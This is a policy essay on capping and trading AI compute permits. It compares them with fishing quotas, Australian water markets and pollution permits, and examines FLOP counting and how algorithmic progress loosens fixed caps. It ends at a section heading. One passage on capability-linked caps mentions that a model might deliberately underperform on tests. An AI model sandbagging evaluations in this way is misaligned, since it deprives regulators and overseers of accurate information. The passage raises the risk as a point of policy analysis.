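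In the main estimates, property rights still lowered the probability of collapse by around 7–8% on average, but the effect took about a decade to appear. The reduction was 7% after 15 years and 21% after 26. Transferable quotas did better than non-transferable ones, and quotas worked best for fast-growing, valuable species in countries with strong protection of ownership.

Studies of the fish stocks themselves are less encouraging. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) found that individual shares kept catches closer to their targets than fleet-wide limits alone, but found no evidence of an effect on biomass, the total weight of fish in the sea. Essington's *Ecological indicators display reduced variation in North American catch share fisheries* covers 15 programmes. The Lenfest Ocean Program, which funded the study, says these programmes had steadier catches and populations, but not necessarily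 larger ones. One possible explanation, from research that Isaksen and Richter review, is that ITQs help overfished stocks and make no difference to healthy ones.

*Which attributes of fishing opportunities are linked to sustainable fishing?* (Oostdijk and Carpenter, 2022) is the study most relevant to compute because it examines the parts of a quota system separately. It classified the rules for 443 fish stocks from 1990 to 2018 by whether there was a quota limit, whether individuals held shares of it, whether they could trade those shares and how long their rights lasted. Quota limits and individual allocation were both associated with less overfishing, and the result for limits was the most robust. The benefits of trade and of long-lasting rights were small or not significant after controls for the other features. An earlier version of the analysis, in Oostdijk's thesis, also followed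 19 fisheries that moved from a common quota to individual ones and found no significant change.

This conflicts with Isaksen and Richter's finding on transferability. Their data cover far more of the world, but they infer the state of most stocks from catches, while Oostdijk relied on proper stock assessments, which are more common in rich countries. Both results are compatible with trading helping somewhat in the right conditions, but neither supports the idea that it can make up for a badly set cap. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of bottom-dwelling fish off western North America, found that fisheries with only a fleet-wide limit also generally met their targets. It concluded that several ways of dividing the catch can work if the total follows scientific advice and is enforced.

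### Iceland's shrinking number of owners

Trade did change who owned the right to fish. When Iceland extended ITQs to all species in 1991, its ten largest fishing companies held 24% of the total quota, measured in cod equivalents. By 2020 the ten largest held 52%, according to *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*, by the research institute Matís. Matís has since updated the figure to 57.7% and puts the share of the twenty largest at 76.8%. Oostdijk reports that jobs in fishing and fish processing fell by more than a third after 1991.

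Iceland caps each company at 12% of the total quota to limit concentration. In January 2023 the Directorate of Fisheries found no company above the cap, and the largest holder, Brim, had 11.34%. But when one company owns less than half of another, their quotas are not counted together, and the large companies have bought stakes in each other. A 2025 draft bill would have lowered that threshold to 20%, but it met heavy criticism and went no further.

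These figures compare Iceland only with its own past, so they can't show how much consolidation would have happened without trade. Matís attributes part of it to modern vessels and processing equipment that only large companies can afford. Frontier AI has a similar cost structure and far fewer companies to begin with. If each holder were limited to 12% of compute permits, it would take at least nine holders to use the whole cap.

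Iceland's experience also shows the risk of official exchange rates. Crews often can't control which species they catch, so the rules let them convert some quota from one species to another at a set ratio. Suppose a tonne of quota for one species rents for $1,000 and converts into two tonnes for another species, which rent for $700 each. A holder can then turn $1,000 of quota into $1,400. Oostdijk and colleagues found that such price gaps helped predict which way holders converted. Overfishing stayed modest in recent years, which they attribute partly to tighter limits on conversion and a ban on converting other quota into cod. New Zealand and Canada abandoned similar schemes, mainly over fears of systematic overfishing. A regulator that let developers swap inference permits for training permits at a fixed rate would face the same problem whenever the amounts swapped had different market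 values.

### The Murray-Darling water market

Irrigators in the Murray-Darling Basin, a large river system in south-eastern Australia, trade two kinds of water right. *Water markets and trade*, from South Australia's Department for Environment and Water, defines an entitlement as a lasting share of the water available in a system, and an allocation as the actual amount that share yields in a given season. If the season's allocation is 60%, a farmer with an entitlement to 100 megalitres (100 million litres) gets 60 megalitres. Water accounts receive their allocation on 1 July, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Murray–Darling Basin*, and holders may use the water, sell it or store it. Local rules determine how much they can carry over to the next year.

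Prices swing with the weather. In the wet year of 2022–23, allocations in the southern basin averaged A$27 per megalitre, and prices approached zero in some places, according to Ricardo's *Water Markets Report* (2023). The average was A$76 the following year, but Ricardo reports that prices roughly tripled between July and September, then fell about 90% by the end of January. According to the 2025 edition, average prices in 2024–25 ranged from A$115 to A$177 across zones, and the major entitlements in the southern basin were worth A$31.9 billion.

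If compute entitlements also yielded a different number of permits each year, developers would find it harder to plan, because they can't easily cut a training run that needs 50 permits down to 30.

Unused and little-used water licences offer the most useful warning for compute. In New South Wales, a "sleeper" licence is one whose holder uses none of the year's water, and a "dozer" is one whose holder uses very little. *Water buybacks and water trading*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report, describes how they became a problem. Water use grew quickly in the 1970s and 1980s. Fearing that irrigators would take too much, New South Wales issued no new licences after 1986, but it left the unused ones in force. Many belonged to livestock farms that kept them in reserve for droughts. Once holders could sell the water separately from the land, they had a reason to put these licences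 on the market.

In a pilot project for trade between states, 99% of the 9.5 gigalitres (billion litres) traded was water that the sellers had not been using. That figure probably overstates the effect in an established market, since the first people to sell are those who need their water least. In a 2004 assessment of northern Victoria, sleepers and dozers still accounted for half of sales.

If there is no firm cap on the total taken from the river, more use leaves less water for the environment. A firm cap keeps the total the same, but active irrigators can then expect smaller allocations in future. The basin's managers told the committee that their cap solved the problem in theory. The committee was not fully convinced, and said the decision to make unused licences tradable had contributed significantly to over-allocation. It still opposed cancelling those licences, because it wanted property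 rights in water to be secure. By January 2013 the national government had bought back entitlements that yielded about 1,119 gigalitres in an average year.

The buybacks also hurt farmers who stayed. Duncan Fraser, a farmer near Hay in New South Wales, belonged to a scheme that held 17 licences and pumped water from the Murrumbidgee River. After everyone else sold out, he still had two licences but could no longer justify running the pumps, because too much water would be lost on the way. Customers who share the power and cooling costs of a small data centre could face a similar problem if most of the others sold their training permits and left. It would be milder because the operator might still fill the space with inference, whereas Fraser had no other use for the pumps.

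### Would idle chips wake up?

Idle chips differ somewhat from sleeper licences because they are expensive to buy and lose value while unused, so their owners already have a strong reason to run them or rent them out. Before water trading, many farmers had no buyer for the water they left in the river. Making compute permits tradable would therefore probably bring into use few chips that the rental market had not already.

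The bigger risk comes from permits that their holders would not use for training. Suppose a government gives every chip owner one permit for each unit of computation its hardware can perform in a year, 1,000 permits in all. In the previous year, the owners used 600 units for training and 300 for inference, and left 100 idle. If permits are not tradable, training might stay near 600 units, because many owners do not want to train models. If they are tradable, developers can buy the other 400 permits and rent or build the chips to use them. Training could then rise by two-thirds, even though the scheme was meant to restrain it.

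A cap of 600 would prevent that rise, but how the government divided it would still matter. Suppose it handed out 0.6 permits per unit of hardware, and the owners who had done all the training had 600 units. They would receive 360 permits and, to keep training at the same level, would have to buy the other 240 from owners who had never trained anything. The cap would hold, but the owners already training would pay for the unused hardware, much as active irrigators paid for the sleepers. This prediction is based on the water record and simple arithmetic.

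### Fish, water and compute compared

| | Fish | Water | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What renews the resource | Breeding by the fish left in the sea | Rain and river flows | Chips perform new operations for as long as they run, and factories add more chips |
| What science sets the cap | Stock assessments | Measurements of flow, storage and river health | No agreed method for finding a safe total |
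| Who bears the harm from overuse | Fishers, through smaller future catches, and the wider ecosystem | Other irrigators, towns and the river | Mostly people who hold no permits |
| Whether the equipment lasts | Boats last for many years | Dams, pumps and channels last for decades | Chips can run for years but lose ground quickly to newer models |
| Whether outsiders can see use | Landings are visible, but fish thrown back at sea are hard to detect | Meters can record pumping, but illegal use may escape them | Large data centres are visible, but the purpose of a computation is not |
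| Whether it crosses borders | Many stocks migrate between countries | The basin crosses state borders within one country | Customers can rent chips abroad, and finished models are easy to copy |

The most important difference is that fish stocks renew themselves, so larger catches later can make up for catching less this year. Leaving a chip idle today doesn't increase the computation available tomorrow, so the benefit of restraint has to come from elsewhere, such as more time for safety research. No growth curve shows how much computation to allow for that purpose, so a compute regulator would have to choose a cap by judgement.

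The stewardship argument is therefore also weaker for compute. If a fish stock recovers and the total quota rises from 50,000 tonnes to 60,000, a fisher with a 2% share can catch 1,200 tonnes instead of 1,000. Even in fisheries, this only partly aligns private and common interests because, as Oostdijk notes, one person gains from overfishing while everyone shares the losses. A holder with 2% who secretly lands an extra tonne keeps its full value and bears perhaps 2% of the lost future catch.

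Making AI safer does not increase the computation a developer's permits allow. A tighter cap would make permits scarcer and more valuable, so a company that planned to sell its permits would have a financial reason to support one. A company that planned to train models would want a looser cap, and would probably have more lobbying power. Developers have some common interest in safety, because a disaster that led the government to cancel permits would hurt every holder, but most of the harm from the disaster would fall on others.

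Borders are a problem for all three resources. Isaksen and Richter explain that fishery quotas became practical after countries gained control of the seas up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts. Quotas still run into trouble when stocks move, and *Fisheries regulatory regimes and resilience to climate change* gives the example of a conflict between the United States and Canada over Pacific salmon. Borders are a harder problem for a national cap on compute, because a company can move its training to another country by signing a rental contract.

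### Would permits end the race for capability?

Supporters of compute permits could borrow the most successful claim about catch shares and argue that secure rights would let AI developers slow down. Whether this argument holds depends on what the developers are racing for.

In an open-access fishery, nobody owns the fish until someone catches them, whereas chips already have owners. A developer that leaves 10,000 chips idle in March still has them in April, and its rivals cannot use up their April capacity in the meantime. Developers compete for new chips when supply is short, but a training permit does not guarantee that they will get any.

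However, a cap could create its own open-access race. Suppose a government allowed 1,000 units of training a year, first come, first served, and four developers each wanted 400. All four would start in January. Two would get 400 units, a third would get 200, and the fourth would get none. Individual permits would prevent this race for the same reason that catch shares spread out the fishing season. So if a government sets a cap, the fishery evidence is a good argument for dividing it among users.

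There is a much weaker case that permits would end developers' existing race for customers, investment and the lead in capability. Suppose two developers have equal permits and must each choose between releasing a model quickly and spending another six months testing it. The invented figures below show what one developer earns.

| | Rival hurries | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hurries | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
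| Developer tests | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns $0.5 billion more by hurrying than by testing. Both would be better off if both tested, but neither can bring that about alone. Their permits don't change these payoffs. A fisher with a secure share, by contrast, gets no extra fish by arriving first.

The best reply is that a binding cap limits how much compute developers can use, even if they keep racing. If total training compute would otherwise double every year, it would go from 1,000 units to 8,000 in three years. Under a fixed cap of 1,000, developers would have an eighth of that. The fishery evidence supports this point, since Oostdijk and Carpenter found that the catch limit itself had the strongest link to less overfishing. According to a fact sheet from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2014), catch shares alone do not make up for catch limits that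 exceed scientific advice.

The reply holds only to the extent that the cap covers what determines speed. Fishers who faced limits on their days at sea bought more powerful boats, and developers would likewise spend more on whatever the permits left out, such as better algorithms, data and researchers. Rivals in countries without a cap could keep accelerating. The leader could also buy its rivals' permits, so slowing it would require a limit on how many permits each holder can have, with stricter ownership rules than Iceland's.

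Even a cap with no loopholes would not change the figures in the table. It would slow the growth of capabilities, but a developer with a finished model would still earn more by skipping the six months of testing, and preventing that would require a rule about testing.

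## What a permit counts, and how better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

How much a cap restrains developers depends partly on what its permits count. A regulator could count the FLOP a developer uses, the hours its chips run, the chips it owns or the megawatts they draw. At first, all four can describe the same amount of computation. But once developers get more computation out of each chip, hour or megawatt, a cap on any of those units allows more computation than a cap on FLOP.

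### Four units for one cap

Suppose a cap allows 10^26 FLOP a year. An H100 running all year at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP, so the cap equals a year's work by about 8,000 H100s, or about 70 million chip-hours. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone draw up to 5.6 megawatts. Now suppose developers replace every H100 with a hypothetical chip that is twice as fast and draws 1,000 watts.

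| Unit | Size of the cap | FLOP it allows with the new chips | Most natural permit holder | What it rewards, besides better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP used | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | AI developer | Nothing |
| Chip-hours | 70 million hours | 2 × 10^26 | Cloud provider | Faster chips |
| Chips owned | 8,000 chips | 2 × 10^26 | Chip owner | Faster chips that never stand idle |
| Megawatts | 5.6 megawatts | 1.4 × 10^26 | Data-centre operator | Energy-efficient chips |

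Only the FLOP permit allows the same amount of computation when hardware improves. It is also the hardest to check, because an inspector has to know how heavily the chips were used and what they were running. An inspector can count chips more easily, and power companies already meter electricity. Under either of the two chip-based permits, however, a developer can also get 25% more FLOP by running its chips at 50% of their peak instead of 40%.

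*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap their total production of robots and compute. The state would auction permits to build either one, let holders trade them, and distribute the revenue to citizens. According to the paper, companies would probably find this harder to evade than a tax on existing hardware because they would have to pay before building, especially if inspectors watched the zones closely.

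Permits for chips or power don't separate training from inference. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. It also cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. A fixed limit on chips would not stop that developer from turning its customers away and raising the 73% to 100%, an increase of 37%, though it probably would not go that far because it would lose revenue that helps pay for the chips.

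If permits are counted in megawatts, the regulator must also specify whether they limit the rate at which a company draws power or the total energy it uses over the year. Bornstein and Bedi, whose scheme covers inference, give the example of a company that receives ten one-megawatt allowances for the year. Drawing ten megawatts all year uses 87,600 megawatt-hours. A limit on total energy would let the company draw 20 megawatts for six months and then stop, while a limit on the rate would never let it draw more than ten.

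### Who has to hold the permit

The point of obligation is the party that must hand over permits. Under a cap on total FLOP, the choice of party doesn't affect the total as long as nobody counts the same operation twice. If a developer uses 6 units at each of three cloud providers, either it hands over 18 permits, or each provider hands over 6 and adds their cost to the rent.

A ceiling on a single model has to apply to the developer, with the providers' records as a check. If the ceiling is 10 units and a developer trains one model using 6 units from each of three providers, no provider sees a breach, because only the developer knows that all 18 units went into the same model.

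Making cloud providers hold the permits would leave the regulator with fewer companies to supervise. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop AI models, so some developers would have to get their permits through a competitor. A provider short of permits could give priority to its own models. If chip owners had to hold the permits instead, the operator of a small data centre would need to understand the permit market even if it had never trained a model.

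Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes that jurisdictions hosting AI systems impose compute limits. Companies would also have to report to a regulator every model above 10^25 FLOP of total compute or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. They would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and later report figures certified by the hardware.

### One chip with three peak rates

A permit measured in FLOP still needs an agreed way to count FLOP. The usual estimate starts from a chip's peak rate, but an H100 has several. On 16-bit numbers, its tensor cores, which multiply whole grids of numbers at once, reach about 989 trillion FLOP/s, while its general-purpose circuits reach about 134 trillion.

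NVIDIA's data sheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the tensor cores. An asterisk marks this figure because it assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications, which involve zeros arranged in a regular pattern. Ordinary training doesn't have this pattern, so the relevant peak for most training runs is 989 trillion.

The choice also changes how chips compare. *Theoretical TFLOPS for FP16, BF16 and TF32 for tensor and non-tensor*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, reproduces an early table with rounded figures for the H100. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 on tensor cores (1,000 trillion FLOP/s against 312 trillion), but only about 1.5 times as fast on the general-purpose circuits (120 trillion against 78 trillion). If each permit covered "one A100 or its equivalent", an owner of 1,000 H100s would need roughly 3,200 permits on the first measure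 and 1,500 on the second.

The difference can also decide whether a law applies. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) give the example of a one-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by using half of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At half of 134 trillion FLOP/s, the same run comes to 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 that the Commission uses as its main sign that a language model is general-purpose.

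Bornstein and Bedi use the H100's lower peak. They assume that a query takes 8 × 10^14 FLOP and that the chip reaches half that peak, which gives 12 seconds per query on one chip, though they report roughly 3. With the tensor-core peak, a query would take 1.6 seconds. At their 40,000 queries a second, the service would need about 480,000 chips if each query takes 12 seconds, or 65,000 if it takes 1.6.

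A developer can count operations from the model's design instead of relying on the chips' peak performance. For many language models, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission lets developers use either method and accepts an error of up to 30%. That tolerance is reasonable for deciding whether a model crosses a threshold, but in a permit market, a 30% error on a run of 100 units would be worth $300 million at $10 million per permit. A regulator would therefore need to require one method and audit its use.

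### Converting between number formats

Chips work faster but less precisely on numbers with fewer binary digits, or bits. An H100's tensor cores perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice their 16-bit rate. A regulator therefore has to decide whether an 8-bit operation uses up as much of a permit as a 16-bit one.

The European Commission counts all operations equally. American export controls on chips instead multiply the peak rate by the number of bits, which gives the H100 nearly the same score in both formats. Another proposal, which falls between the two, would convert everything into "standard FLOP", counting a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7, an 8-bit one as 1, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. These rates are provisional, and the proposal's preferred method for setting them is to train models that differ only in number format and compare how well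 they predict text.

A permit that covers 10^24 operations in 16 bits would also cover 10^24 in 8 bits if all operations counted equally, 1.2 × 10^24 at the "standard FLOP" rates, and 2 × 10^24 under the export-control method. If 8-bit training works nearly as well as 16-bit, the export-control method almost doubles the useful training under the cap. If it works much worse, equal counting discourages 8-bit training even where it would save chip time. Companies would move towards whichever format the official rate undercounted, as with Iceland's exchange rates between fish species.

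### What counts as training

Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, partly for practical reasons. They noted that scaling laws describe how performance depends on pretraining compute, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would require repeated measurement. Six months after their paper, the case for this approach had weakened. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that developers were turning to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He thought the AI Act's threshold might miss the source of these models' abilities unless regulators read the phrase about cumulative training compute quite broadly.

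The Commission's guidelines define training compute broadly. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, apart from listed exceptions. The guidelines still exclude the compute a finished model uses to reason for longer on a user's request.

In reinforcement learning, the amount of computation a permit counts depends heavily on how it defines training. Running one token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts at problems, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the best ones takes 6 × 10^23. Over three-quarters of the computation is therefore inference, which a permit covering only parameter updates would not count.

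The Commission has a rule for synthetic data, which is training data that a model has generated. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. Some in the industry object that companies rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in a final training run, which makes it hard to assign the compute to one model. A cap on total compute wouldn't require assigning it, because generating the data would use up permits whichever model was trained on it.

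Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. In a permit market, this exemption could become a loophole. A developer that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data could publish it, train on it and save five permits, worth $50 million at the price used above. Its rivals would get the data too, so publishing would be worthwhile only when permits were expensive or the data was of little use to others.

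In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, called the parent. The Commission counts the computation that generates the parent's answers but not the computation that trained the parent. It also leaves out the training of helper models, such as those that score attempts during reinforcement learning. A company could use a lot of computation to train a better scoring model, improve its main product with it, and count only the computation used to train the main product.

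According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another's model, for example by fine-tuning it, normally becomes a provider with duties of its own only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modifier can use up to 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties. This exemption spares small companies paperwork, but if a permit system copied it, a hundred modifiers could each use 10^25 FLOP without a permit, adding 10^27 FLOP outside the cap.

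People have long worried that developers could avoid compute thresholds by dividing one project into several runs. Four models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each stay below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If the developer merges their parameters into one model, the Commission adds up the four runs, for a total of 3.6 × 10^25. It also treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so stopping and restarting doesn't reset the count. Splitting a project doesn't reduce the total FLOP it uses, so under a cap on total FLOP it helps the developer only if small runs need no permit.

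Experiments are the largest gap. The Commission excludes exploratory research that benefits the model only through what people learn from it. If the final run takes a tenth of a developer's research compute, as felipecalerof estimates, this exclusion could leave most of the other nine-tenths uncounted. The boundary will also become harder to draw as AI systems take over more of the research, because results may then pass from one program to another without a person learning from them.

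### Counting everything that went into a model

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, proposes a much broader count in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*. He starts from a single output and includes every computation that could have changed it. That covers the inference that produced the output, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If any of the data came from another AI model, he also counts the computation behind that model, and continues back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input. When it is unclear whether an earlier computation mattered, he counts it.

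Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a base model and 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune it. The developer then uses 10^23 to generate answers from the fine-tuned model and 10^24 to train a small model to imitate them. Aguirre would count all four amounts toward the small model, about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission would count only the last two, 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1/94 as much. Aguirre's figure better reflects where the small model's abilities came from.

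Aguirre designed this method for limits on individual models, which he would set at 10^27 FLOP of total compute and 10^20 FLOP/s in operation. It doesn't suit a market in total compute. If the developer distilled ten small models from the same parent, the method would count the parent eleven times and give the family a total above 10^27 FLOP, although the chips would have performed only about 1.1 × 10^26. A permit for total use should count each operation once, in the year the chips perform it. A separate ceiling on individual models could still use his method.

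Tracing the history of data may be impossible in practice, because much of the text now online comes from AI models and nobody recorded the compute used to produce it. In his proposal for "standard FLOP", Aguirre suggests a cut-off so that data that provably existed before September 2021 adds nothing to the count. He also excludes trial models that people examined and discarded, so his method, like the Commission's, leaves out much of the compute used in research.

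### Why a fixed cap loosens

Even a perfect count of FLOP would not hold capability constant. Researchers keep finding training methods that need less computation for the same result. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for these improvements: the amount that would have been needed for the same result with the methods of a base year. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years

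effective compute = training compute × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after two years a training run capped at 10^26 FLOP can achieve what would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start with g = 3, or 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP with g = 6.

Estimates of g vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites work from 2024 that put it at 2.83, a rate that doubles effective compute every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. In December 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated about 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

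*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a figure of about 3.5 from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Suppose that quadrupling compute doubles the length of task a model can handle if methods stay the same. Quadrupling task length in a year would then take sixteen times the compute. If compute grew only fourfold, better methods account for the other factor of four. This approach includes improvements made after pretraining. Its main weakness is the assumed effect of compute, which the paper estimated from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

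A more direct check is to find newer models that match an older one with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. It had few models to compare and calls the method quite unreliable. Other estimates of this catch-up rate range from 16 to 60 times a year. Catching up is probably easier than advancing, because a follower can distil an existing model and knows which ideas worked. Catch-up rates are therefore more relevant to a rule that exempts small training runs. For a cap meant to slow the leading developers, it matters more how much better a model they can build with the same compute.

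| Yearly improvement in methods | What 10^26 FLOP is worth after two years | Cap that would keep effective compute at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 |

A fixed cap would still slow progress considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Progress that now takes one year would then take about two and a half years under the cap. If methods improve sixfold a year, it would take just under two years.

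The cap might also slow the improvement of methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many of the measured gains depend on scale: a new method may save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. Extrapolating from its experiments, the paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such scale-dependent changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If that is right, growing compute produced some of what looks like steady invention, and a cap would have reduced those gains.

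Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so a cap that covers experiments would limit training runs and also slow the search for better methods. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. If better methods followed the same rule, cutting research compute by three-quarters would halve the pace of improvement, and g would fall from 3 to about 1.7. Gan assumes the square-root relationship, which nobody has tested under a real cap. Still, these arguments suggest that forecasts based on past values of g overstate how fast a comprehensive cap would loosen. They apply less strongly to a cap that covers only final training runs, since developers could spend the compute they saved on finding better methods.

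### Fishing days in the Pacific

Fishery regulators have faced the same problem. A catch share limits how many fish a holder takes, but some governments limit effort, meaning the time or equipment that goes into fishing. A compute permit resembles an effort limit because it restricts what goes into a model but not the result.

The best-known market in fishing effort is the Vessel Day Scheme, run since 2007 by a group of Pacific island states called the Parties to the Nauru Agreement. It covers purse seiners, ships that surround a school of tuna with a net. The member states set a total number of fishing days for the year, divide it among themselves and sell days to fishing companies. A state can transfer spare days to another.

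Days are easier to count than fish, since satellites can track where a ship is. But a large ship can catch more in a day than a small one, so the scheme uses conversion rates. For each day it fishes, a ship longer than 80 metres uses one and a half days of quota, and a ship under 50 metres uses half a day. These rates have the same weakness as conversion rates for number formats. A ship of 79 metres uses a third less quota than one of 81 metres, although the two probably catch about the same.

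A boat's catching power also depends on more than its size. Crews buy better sonar and use floating devices that attract fish and report by satellite how many are underneath. Fisheries scientists call the resulting increase in catching power effort creep. In a 2019 review of measurements from many fisheries, Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly estimated that it is typically a few per cent a year.

If a fleet is allowed 40,000 fishing days a year and catches 30 tonnes a day, it takes 1.2 million tonnes a year. If its catching power rises 3% a year, the same number of days will yield about 1.6 million tonnes a year after a decade, provided the fish are as plentiful as before. To keep the catch at its old level, managers would have to cut the total to about 29,800 days.

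Fishery managers have time to notice and respond, because catching power that grows 3% a year takes 23 years to double. Effective compute would double in under eight months at g = 3 and in under five at g = 6. One year of algorithmic improvement at g = 3 would loosen a cap as much as about 37 years of effort creep at 3%. Managers can also use landings and stock assessments to tell when a limit on fishing days has become too loose. An AI regulator would have to rely on tests of what models can do, and the results are much harder to reduce to a single number.

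### Lowering the cap over time

The obvious remedy is to shrink the cap on a published schedule. If the cap falls to a third of its previous level every year, 10^26 FLOP becomes 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Developers can plan for this, and percentage shares make it easy to apply. But the regulator has to guess g in advance. If methods improve sixfold each year, effective compute still doubles annually and reaches eight times its original level after three years. If they improve only twofold, effective compute falls by a third each year, to 30% of its original level after three years.

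A shrinking limit also applies to more people over time. In *How to not build AGI*, Keep the Future Human cites a study in which image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would do the work of 10^27 after five years. Hardware also gets cheaper, so a limit that once affected a few companies could eventually affect university laboratories. Aguirre accepts that compute might become largely irrelevant as a measure, and that regulators would then need rules based on capability or risk.

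Alternatively, the regulator could tie the cap to measured progress. Each year, it could have a laboratory train a small model to a fixed test score using the best known methods. If this took 10^22 FLOP in the first year and 2 × 10^21 in the second, methods would have improved fivefold and the cap would fall from 10^26 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A measured rate is better than a guess made years earlier, but the laboratory wouldn't know the methods that companies keep secret. If gains increase with scale, a small model would also understate the improvement in large ones.

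Testing the companies' own models would avoid these two problems but create others. If the tests showed strong capabilities, every developer would lose permits, so each would have a reason to make its models look weaker. Heim and Koessler note that companies might choose convenient tests or design models to do badly on them, and that a model might deliberately underperform. The results would also come too late to set the terms of the training run that produced the model, as with Christoph's risk multiplier.

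Heim and Koessler also discuss a threshold that moves automatically with the largest model, for instance by staying at a tenth of that model's training compute. This may work for deciding which models deserve attention, but it would be circular for a cap, because the cap helps determine how large the largest model can be.

Regular review lets people decide when to adjust a limit. The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's thresholds to account for better algorithms, and Heim and Koessler recommended checking the American threshold, which no longer exists, at least every couple of months. They point out that better algorithms don't always justify a proportionate cut. Society may learn to defend itself against a given capability, or experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, so the rate of algorithmic progress is an upper limit on how fast a threshold would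 need to fall to account for it. The same applies to a cap meant to limit danger, but society's adaptation is a weaker reason to relax a cap meant to slow AI development overall.

Reviews are slow, however, and every permit holder would have money at stake in the result. A year's delay at g = 6 makes the cap six times as loose, so developers would have reason to ask for one. A safer design would shrink the cap by default and let reviews adjust the rate within published limits. If the cap fell to a third of its level each year by default, and a review could change that to anything between a half and a sixth, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would be between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 after one year. Developers would know this range before they bought permits, and the cap would keep falling even if a review stalled.

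## Who receives the permits first, and what trading changes

Once a government has chosen a unit and a cap, it has to decide who gets the permits first. According to standard economic theory, this choice determines who makes money but not who ends up using the permits, because trade moves them to the same users regardless. This theory is also the main argument for letting companies trade, but it depends on conditions that compute may not meet.

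### The case for trade

The Canadian economist John Dales proposed a market in rights to pollute in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). In 1972 Montgomery, in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, showed mathematically that such a market can meet a pollution target at the lowest total cost. A factory that can cut its pollution cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to a factory that can't. Applied to compute, the argument has four premises:

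- each unit of compute does the same harm, whoever uses it
- no buyer or seller is big enough to set the price
- trading costs very little
- the regulator catches cheats

Suppose a large laboratory and a small one share a cap of 80 units of compute. For a laboratory already using q units, one more is worth 100 − q million dollars if it is the large laboratory and 60 − q million if it is the small one. If the government gives each of them 40 permits, another unit is worth $60 million to the large laboratory and $20 million to the small one, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. They stop trading when another unit is worth the same to both, which happens when the large laboratory has 60 units, the small one has 20 and the price is $40 million.

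The buyer values the 20 traded units at $1 billion, an average of $50 million each, and the seller values them at $600 million, so the trade adds $400 million in value. The buyer pays $800 million, so each laboratory gains $200 million. If every unit does $40 million of harm, the total harm is $3.2 billion before and after the trade, so nobody else loses.

The laboratories reach the same result however the government first distributes the permits. If the large laboratory received all 80, it would sell 20 to the small one, and if the small one received them all, the large one would buy 60. Economists call this the independence property. An article in HuffPost stresses its importance in politics, because a government can set the cap first and then distribute the permits in whatever way wins enough support to pass the law. The article claims independence only for permits that a government gives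 away. An auction leads to the same use in this example, but in practice the cost of buying permits could stop a young company from training.

### When harm grows with the size of the user

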